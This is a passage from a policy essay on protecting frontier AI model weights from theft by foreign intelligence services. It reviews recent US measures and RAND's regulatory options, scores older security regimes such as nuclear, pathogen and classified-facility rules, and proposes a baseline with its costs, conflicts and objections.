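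Congress also addressed AI security in the defense law of December 2025, whose section 1513 concerns AI that the Pentagon buys. According to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, section 6601 directs the NSA's AI Security Center to develop guidance for protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Although this measure comes closer than the other two to naming the right attacker and includes sabotage, which RAND left out, the guidance is not binding.

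### What had arrived by the October deadline

The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. By early December the government appeared not to have published a list of the companies that had joined a section 4(c) partnership or the terms they had accepted. There may be good reason to keep some of this secret, since a list of partners and services would interest a thief, but outsiders cannot tell whether the most exposed developers are getting help.

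Related documents did appear, including an advisory dated September 8 on the defense department's media site about "malicious distillation" by AI companies based in China. In mid-October the NSA, CISA and a center at NIST issued advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents. Such advice is useful after something has gone wrong, but it is not a plan for keeping a state from obtaining model weights.

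The clearest sign of activity came on December 8, when the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI developers' models, research and people, and that it was working with the companies against that threat. The statement, as reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), named no company and described no particular service.

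On October 4, the president announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred name for AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026) reports that the task force's first official meeting, on October 15, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force plans a system through which developers would give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems, and its leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". According to a White House account, participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

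Such a reporting system would carry information from the companies to the government. A developer facing a foreign intelligence service also needs information from the government, preferably before a theft occurs.

On September 29 the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with the president. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. The president called the accord "morally binding", and it leaves open the possibility that these steps might later become law. An outside audit could be valuable, but how much it helps security depends on whether the auditor has to test the company's defenses against a state attacker, and to what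 standard.

### Whether the state has enough people

The state can provide the help it offers only if it has enough staff. Clearance investigations already take months, DCSA assesses only about half of the facilities due for an annual check, and CISA has lost most of its chemical security staff.

In early 2025 CISA also ended contracts for some red team specialists, who tested other organizations' networks by attacking them. Christopher Chenoweth, who had worked on one of these contracts, wrote that the decision affected more than 100 people. CISA replied that it had not laid off its own red team and had only ended duplicate work. Even by CISA's account, fewer people were available to run the kind of test that a performance standard for model weights would need.

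Geller (2026) notes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which has years of experience working with private companies on computer security, also has no visible place in the new task force. The White House seems aware of a shortage of expertise, since NSPM-11 tells agencies to use special pay and hiring powers for AI experts and to start a reserve of non-government experts they could call on.

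However, these agencies deal with thousands of operators, and there are only a few frontier developers. Suppose there are five, and a team of ten spends three months a year testing each one's security with a serious attempt at theft. That comes to 150 person-months, or about 13 full-time experts. If each developer had 30 people who needed the deepest vetting, the total would be 150, a tiny fraction of the clearances the government already handles. The government could do both if it gave the work priority. The hard part would be finding 13 people who can attack a training cluster as well as a foreign intelligence service can, because developers would pay them far more than the government would.

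There is also a gap in who qualifies. NSPM-11 and section 6601 rely on the AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. According to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, its mission is to promote secure AI within national security systems and the defense industry. A developer with no defense work falls outside that description, although section 4(c) seems broad enough to include it.

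### Can a company be told to withstand a state?

There are good reasons to make the developer responsible for defending against state hackers. The developer created the model, profits from it and decides how many copies exist. It also controls the only place where anyone can see a theft happening. Defense contractors already have to take measures against state hackers, and nobody suggests that the Pentagon should run their networks. If the government promised to handle foreign spies, a developer would have less reason to spend money on stopping them and could blame the government for every break-in.

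*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not "a private business decision". A company's board weighs the company's own losses from a theft, but much of the harm would fall on the country. The argument is especially strong for unreleased models. The public does not yet benefit from them, and *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, treats their theft as a greater danger to American interests than the theft of public models.

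This argument supports regulation as much as government help, because a board that ignores the harm to others may also decline an offer of partnership. The objections to placing the duty on the company alone are more practical. American law generally forbids a company to break into an attacker's computers, so it can't disrupt the operation at its source. A company also has no spies and can't expel a diplomat or arrest a courier. These limits are partly why RAND doubted that a company could reach SL5 without the national security agencies.

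A rule that no developer can meet would also put every developer in constant breach. The regulator could then punish whichever it liked, or else everyone would learn to ignore the rule.

Nuclear power faced a version of this problem after September 11, when critics wanted the NRC to make plants defend themselves against hijacked airliners. In 2007 the commission refused to add air attack to the design basis threat, reasoning that stopping aircraft was the job of the military and the aviation authorities. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2009. Operators still had to limit the damage from an attack by planning how to keep the fuel cool after a large explosion or fire, whatever the cause.

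Congress also decided in advance who would compensate the public for nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, reactor owners carry private insurance and contribute to a shared industry fund if one plant's losses exceed that coverage. The law excludes claims arising from an act of war. No comparable arrangement exists for victims of an attack using a stolen AI model.

The airliner precedent needs some adjustment for AI because a developer may never learn who copied its weights or how much the thief spent, whereas anybody can tell an airliner from a truck bomb. The developer could blame a top-priority state operation for almost any theft. Investigators should therefore look at how the thief got the weights. If the thief used a weakness that the baseline required the company to close, the company should answer for the theft, even if the thief was a superpower. If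 the company had met the baseline and the thief used a weakness the company could not reasonably have found, the state shares responsibility.

A foreign service recruited an employee at the invented developer. If he was able to copy the weights by himself because a manager had switched off the two-person approval, the company is at fault. If the service instead altered a chip at the factory in a way that neither the company's tests nor the government's could detect, fining the company would achieve little. The company should still have to show that its limit on outgoing data was working, report the theft at once and preserve the evidence.

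A fair division would make the company responsible for withstanding the standard operations of state hackers, which is roughly SL4, and for paying to do so. Above that level, the state should share the defense by supplying what only it has: secret warnings, searches of government records, first-rate red teams and action against the attackers abroad. A developer that refused this help could not later excuse a breach by saying the attacker was too strong. An agency that had a warning and failed to pass it on should have to explain itself to Congress, since otherwise the state would face no penalty for failing to do its part.

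### When help becomes control

Some developers may refuse the state's help because they fear what comes with it, and NSPM-11 gives them reason for that fear. Section 3(b) requires national security agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year at a time.

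One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The background is a February 2026 dispute in which Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon insisted on setting its own rules. The Secretary of Defense declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The case was in federal court in September.

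Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, a former NSA official, sees the termination clause as a backstop for a government that depends on technology it did not build and cannot replace. That is a fair concern, since an army can't have a supplier switching off its tools during a battle. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology.

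On its face, the clause does not punish a company for declining a security partnership. The partnerships are voluntary, and a company with no federal contract or subcontract has nothing to terminate. But the clause can still conflict with the partnerships. Section 3(b) lists "threat intelligence sharing" among the possible reasons for an exception, which suggests that its drafters knew terminating a contract could also cut off the warnings.

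Suppose the invented developer quarrels with the Pentagon over how the military may use its model and loses its defense contract. It would no longer need classified information, so DCSA could end its facility clearance. Its security chief would then lose access to secret reports about the foreign service trying to steal its model weights, even though the weights would still be just as valuable to that service.

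The rule against modifying a military system could also slow the response to sabotage. If the developer discovered hidden behavior in a model that the armed forces were using, it would want to replace the model immediately but would first need approval. A contract could name an official who can give that approval at any hour.

In December, after AI developers found weaknesses in widely used encryption, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering new limits on such research. According to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026), these included requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive AI work on codes and giving the agency the first look at any significant result. Companies had reportedly paused some of their work under pressure from the NSA, which denied that it was slowing the technology down. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry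 clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts thought the controls would harm national security.

The June executive order raises similar doubts. Its framework is voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the government had not published the framework by mid-October. In August, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). A request from an agency that can also recommend restrictions is hard to refuse, and a company that agrees to an unpublished rule can't easily show that officials have exceeded it.

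The NSA has a further conflict of interest. It defends networks, but it also breaks into them abroad and studies codes to read foreign messages. An NSA red team would learn how to enter a developer's systems, and the agency might find the developer's discoveries useful. The NSA is probably still the best source of red-team help, because few others understand state attackers as well.

The state should still help developers protect themselves. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry, according to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026). Such cooperation would be easier to accept if its terms were public and the help did not depend on a company's sales to the government. A statute could require agencies to warn any registered developer, including one in a lawsuit with the Pentagon, of a specific threat to its weights.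 This duty would apply to whoever holds the weights, as the pathogen rules apply to whoever holds the pathogen. The statute could also limit what a red team may keep or pass on, and let an inspector general check that the team had obeyed.

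## Assembling a baseline for one AI developer

A duty to warn developers would be one part of a baseline, and the older regimes could supply most of the others. A drafter deciding what to take from each could start with the study by Mitch and colleagues at RAND, which is the fullest attempt so far to turn such regimes into a plan for AI.

### What RAND learned from other industries

Mitch and colleagues say they cover seven cases but list eight: chemical plants, nuclear reactors, facility clearances, the Pentagon's contract clause on computer security, the electric grid, health records, payment cards and FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and computer security in early 2025. Few of them worked for AI developers at the time, and some officials were reluctant to talk while a new administration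 was taking over.

The study leaves out pathogen laboratories, SCIFs (the rooms with the strictest security rules) and weapons sites, so it doesn't cover the FBI's check on people who work with pathogens or the Energy Department's list of attackers its sites must defend against.

Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs four elements, and that security suffers when any of them is weak:

- **Leadership.** Some body needs the legal authority, staff and expertise to run the regime. The electric grid's industry group had voluntary standards that some companies did not fully follow, and in 2005 Congress gave it the power to penalize them.
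- **Requirements.** Companies need to know what they must do. The grid's standards omitted some recommended computer security practices.
- **Verification.** Someone has to check. When the health department began auditing a sample of organizations instead of relying on their self-assessments, it found widespread noncompliance.
- **Enforcement.** Breaking the rules must cost something. In practice, regulators seldom impose penalties and usually give a company time to fix the problem first.

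These lessons are about getting companies to follow rules, and compliance is easier to observe than whether the rules stop thieves. The team acknowledges that it had too little public data on security performance to show which approach works best.

### RAND's four options

SAFE-AI, the plan with the compute tiers, would need an act of Congress. A regulator in the Commerce Department would approve security plans, inspect developers and send government teams to attack their systems. A developer that failed would get a deadline for repairs, such as 30 days for a critical fault. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, but SAFE-AI suggests capping them at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. A developer with $2 billion in revenue would reach that $40 million cap six days after the initial fine, and the regulator's only real leverage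 would then be its power to suspend training.

SecureAI, the plan based on federal purchasing rules, has three grades of authorization. The lowest corresponds to SL1 through SL3, the middle to SL4, and the highest, for secret and top secret data, to SL5.

Under the industry plan, developers would form a consortium to write standards, accredit auditors and publish a list of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its rulings, and a member that failed could lose its certificate. Under the remaining option, developers would regulate themselves, with no imposed standard. The government would work with them on common standards and help with threat intelligence, test attacks and vetting.

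| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | Low |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | High |

The ratings are the team's judgments, and they depend heavily on how many developers each option would cover. SecureAI's top grade is stricter than SAFE-AI, which aims roughly at SL3 and SL4, but SecureAI rates lower on security because developers could choose not to join. The rating for industry certification is also shaky, since a more detailed comparison in the same study lists its burden as moderate.

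Mitch and colleagues think the choice among the four should depend mainly on how dangerous the models are and whether the market gives companies enough reason to protect them, and they don't recommend one over the others. For a developer that foreign intelligence services are trying to steal from, SAFE-AI is the best frame, because it is the only one of the four that the developer can't decline. It leaves most of the detailed requirements for later, and the older regimes can help fill them in.

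### How well each regime fits

The scores below run from 0 (the regime offers almost nothing on that point) to 3 (a drafter could copy it with few changes). They are judgments based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Regime | Strength of attacker | Reach over private assets | Fit for an asset that can be copied | Tolerance of foreign staff | Speed of revision | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
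| Weapons sites | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facility clearances | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SCIFs | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CMMC | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chemical plants | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Pathogen laboratories | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

**Strength of attacker.** Weapons sites plan for armed groups with inside help, and SCIF rules guard against spies who can hide a microphone in a wall or pick up stray radio signals. Facility clearances and CMMC are also aimed at foreign states, but a clearance is mainly a check on the company, and even CMMC's Level 3 lacks defenses that SL4 requires. Officials wrote the chemical and pathogen rules mostly to stop terrorists and rogue insiders.

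These rules differ in whom they cover. The chemical and pathogen rules applied to anyone who held the covered chemicals or pathogens. Clearance rules and CMMC bind private companies, but only to protect the government's information. The government owns the weapons sites, and it accredits SCIFs only for classified intelligence.

**Copying.** No regime gets a 3, because none sets a hardware limit on how much data can leave a network. Clearances, SCIFs and CMMC come closest, since they protect information that a thief can take without removing the original. Weapons sites get a point for forbidding anyone to be alone with bomb material. Pathogen laboratories get one because their guidance on insiders suits an asset that a thief can multiply, although their inventories would not detect the theft of a trace amount. The chemical rules measured stocks in pounds, which would not detect copying.

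**Foreign staff.** The chemical program checked names against a watchlist but did not exclude anyone by nationality. The pathogen rules exclude most nationals of a few countries. CMMC requires contractors to screen people but has no citizenship requirement of its own. Export rules can still bar foreigners from particular files. At the weapons sites, the Department of Energy's *DOE O 142.3C* (2026) allows foreign nationals to do unclassified work on approved assignments. Clearances and access to SCIFs are limited almost entirely to citizens.

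**Speed of revision.** Several of these rules change much more slowly than AI developers release models. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. The Energy Department took 21 months to replace its 1999 attacker list, enough time for about 13 releases at that pace. Changes to CMMC or the clearance rules generally need a formal rulemaking, and DHS did not update its computer security guidance for chemical plants for a decade. SCIF specifications are easier to reissue, and pathogen laboratories review their own plans every year.

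**Proof** is the weakest column. Weapons sites hold mock attacks, which produce real evidence, but Y-12 failed to stop three activists. Clearance ratings are good but cover only about half of the facilities due for review. Chemical inspectors found many gaps, but outsiders can't check how much security improved. Pathogen laboratories reported no thefts in 2024, but a vial count wouldn't reveal one. There is no public evidence of how well SCIFs keep spies out, and the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments before they could show results.

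A drafter can give more weight to the criterion they care about most. In these totals, either reach or the attacker's strength counts three times.

| Regime | Equal weights | Reach counts three times | Attacker counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen laboratories | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Chemical plants | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| CMMC | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Weapons sites | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| SCIFs | 7 | 7 | 13 |
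| Facility clearances | 7 | 9 | 11 |

Pathogen laboratories lead chemical plants by one point when all criteria have equal weight. Tripling the weight of reach leaves that lead unchanged and puts the other regimes further behind. Tripling the attacker's weight moves weapons sites and SCIFs ahead of pathogen laboratories, but doubling it doesn't change the leader. Several gaps are only one point, so a reader who disagrees with one score could reorder the middle of the table.

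Total scores can also mislead, because a regime with no reach doesn't apply to a private developer, however strong its protections are. No regime scores above 1 on both reach and strength, because the government has set its toughest rules where it already owned the site or the secret information. A baseline for AI therefore has to take its legal reach from the regimes that score higher on reach, and most of its defenses from those that score higher on strength.

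### The parts and what they take

The invented developer would fall under a statute like SAFE-AI that covers anyone who holds frontier weights, just as the pathogen rules cover anyone who holds a listed pathogen. The June 2026 executive order can't replace such a statute because it authorizes no mandatory license and, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes, no mandatory preclearance or permit.

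The parts below are listed in the order the company should start them. The times and prices come from the older regimes, so they are only a rough guide for an AI developer.

| Part | Main source | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval for copies, a register of every copy, and deadlines for repairs | Weapons sites | No figure | No figure |
| A public outline of the attacker, with a restricted annex | Nuclear plants and weapons sites | 21 months for the 2003 attacker list | No figure |
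| Registration, a tier and a security plan | Chemical plants | 60 days for the survey, 120 for the plan | No figure |
| A responsible senior manager and disclosure of foreign owners | Facility clearances | 40 weeks or more if foreign ownership needs a remedy | No figure |
| Vetting, with a deeper check for the 30 people who can copy weights | Pathogen laboratories | Five to eight months for a check as deep as a clearance | No figure |
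| Computer controls, plus a hardware limit on outgoing data | CMMC Level 3 and RAND's SL4 | Up to 180 days to close minor gaps | $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment |
| Enclosures for the machines that hold weights | SCIFs | 12 to 24 months or longer | $350 to $1,000 per square foot |
| A staged theft | Weapons sites | Two to eight months | Free to some companies |

The company can adopt the first part immediately, since it needs no official's permission to require a second approval. It should also start the vetting, the ownership disclosures and the design of the enclosures early and run them in parallel, which might take two years. Finishing each before starting the next could take more than three.

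Construction makes up most of the costs that can be priced. If each of the two data centers needed a 50,000-square-foot enclosure and the office needed a 1,000-square-foot weights room, the total would be about $35 million to $101 million. That excludes shielded racks, special chips, escorts and the income lost if part of a cluster has to shut down. For comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

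For computer controls, the baseline should start from an existing set and add an AI supplement, as the Foundation for American Innovation recommends. NIST has drafted part of that supplement, guidance on securing AI data centers, and took comments on it until September 25, 2026. The guidance may become part of federal purchasing requirements, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

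The Pentagon could apply some of these controls, at least to models it buys, before Congress passes a new statute. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the strictest tier of the Pentagon's AI security framework to give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". It also requires an implementation plan with milestones, funding and measures of effectiveness. If the Pentagon published that plan, outsiders could check it.

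A staged theft comes last in the table because it tests everything else, but the company shouldn't wait two years for one. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which government attackers work openly with the company's defenders and show them what they missed. Private test attacks typically last two to three months, but CISA's team once spent eight months on a single federal agency, which is closer to how a patient intelligence service would behave. The government doesn't charge defense contractors or operators of critical infrastructure for such tests, and the invented developer already has a defense contract.

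The regulator needs time to prepare too. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that even the government's faster hiring methods routinely take three to six months. If the new inspectors also needed top secret clearances, they might not see the restricted annex until about a year after the agency began recruiting.

This baseline aims at SL4. For SL5, Nevo would add a feasibility study before the small trial sites and build full data centers after them. The government would own the data centers and run them with companies, much as it runs the Energy Department's laboratories. The developer would be a tenant, and the officials guarding its weights would have the same power over the building that officials have at Y-12.

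### Where the parts conflict

The worst conflict is over staff. Only American citizens can hold a full security clearance. This rules out all 60 of the hypothetical developer's foreign nationals, including about nine of the 30 people who would still be able to copy the weights.

Mitch and colleagues describe two forms of government investigation. Officials could extend ordinary clearances to people in sensitive AI jobs, which would use an existing process but exclude all nine foreign nationals. Or they could run only parts of the clearance investigation, such as a search for ties to foreign intelligence services, and report the risks to the company without granting a clearance. This second option would be open to foreign nationals but would need new legal authority.

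The tailored investigation suits this company better. It could cover all 30 people, while a few citizens also got clearances to read secret warnings. The agencies could pass the rest of the team short declassified extracts, known as "tearlines", that describe a threat without revealing how the government learned of it. However, investigators may find it hard to check someone's past in an uncooperative country. If they can't reach a conclusion, the company should give that person work that doesn't involve copying weights.

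Export rules would still apply to the nine. Just Security recommends a technology control plan, which sets out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions, and has long been used in other industries. An AI developer would also need to log its staff's prompts to unreleased models and the responses, because a model can produce controlled information that isn't in any file. Chinese nationals face a further barrier because the government's policy is to deny them licenses for military technical data. A Chinese engineer might be able to work on the model but not on tests that try to draw weapons information out of it.

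The construction schedule conflicts with the rule, proposed earlier, that a developer must have its defenses ready before it trains a Tier 1 model. A developer that releases a model every 49 days would release about 15 during two years of construction. The regulator could forbid large training runs until the enclosures were finished, which would be safest for the new weights but could ruin the company, or it could allow training under temporary protection. That protection should include two-person approval, the hardware limit, guards at the server hall and a successful staged theft test, and it should expire on a fixed date.

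Fines can also undermine honest testing, because a developer that expects one for every weakness will try to keep government testers away from its least secure systems. But full immunity would let a company collect warnings for years and repair nothing. A reasonable compromise is to waive the fine for a fault found in a government test if the company repairs it by the deadline, and to double the usual fine if it doesn't. The waiver shouldn't cover faults the company already knew about and hid.

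### Objections to a combined regime

One objection is that small developers could not afford the baseline. The study's cases give this some support. Security rules deterred some small firms from defense work, and small health care providers struggled to write the risk assessments the law required. A baseline assembled from six regimes could burden small developers more than any one of those regimes would.

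Most small developers would avoid the expensive requirements because their models would be in lower tiers. A small company with a dangerous distilled model is the hard case. Its construction costs would be lower, perhaps $2 million or less, because the enclosure only has to hold the machines with the weights. The paperwork and vetting wouldn't be reduced in the same way, so the regulator should provide templates and free advice, as other agencies do.

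A small company might also rent space in a secure building. The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered a plan for high-security AI computing facilities for national security agencies. Congress would have to open these facilities, or similar ones, to private tenants. Until then, some small companies would have to give up their most dangerous models. That would hurt competition, but a small company's weights would be just as valuable to a thief as a large company's.

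**Security would slow research**, at least for people who work directly on the weights. Nevo answers this objection by saying that developing security tools slows nobody down until someone has to use them. That answer holds for research on secure chips and buildings, but not for a binding baseline, which would require developers to use the tools.

The baseline puts the strictest controls on 30 people, while the other 170 can still run experiments through approved tools. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to weigh slower development against the security benefit. An AI regulator could make the same comparison with data from trial runs and drop a control that delayed researchers without hindering the staged thefts.

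**Companies would treat the rules as a checklist.** One security expert told RAND's team that organizations under detailed rules may assume they are secure once they complete the steps, but a security manager found the detailed rules for classified work easier to understand and follow. Independent checks can also fail. Researchers evaluating payment card security scanners found that some missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates.

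Combining several regimes increases this danger, because each has its own forms. The developer should therefore write one security plan for one regulator, which would accept equivalent work done for the Pentagon. More importantly, the developer should fail if mock attackers in a staged theft get a dummy file out unnoticed, even if its paperwork is complete. The attackers can become predictable too, so the regulator should change the teams and methods from one test to the next.

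**Rivals abroad would gain.** American rules don't bind Chinese developers, so an American company that spends two years rebuilding its data centers may lose ground to a Chinese one that doesn't. A baseline shared by all American developers removes this disadvantage against domestic competitors but not against foreign ones.

The main reply, from IAPS's *After Mythos*, is that stolen weights and know-how could let adversaries reproduce American capabilities and shorten their own research. Suppose the baseline delays each new model by two months. A foreign rival that trains its own models gains two months, but one that steals the finished weights gets the model at once and avoids the whole cost of training it. The delay is worth accepting if it prevents enough thefts, and the NSA's statement that foreign services are targeting developers suggests that theft is a real possibility.

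The reply is weaker against a rival that doesn't need to steal the file. The rival could train its own model on the public model's answers, and an enclosure wouldn't stop that. The baseline should therefore start with the controls that hinder theft most and research least, such as two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. The regulator should demand slower and more expensive controls only for models whose theft would do the most harm.
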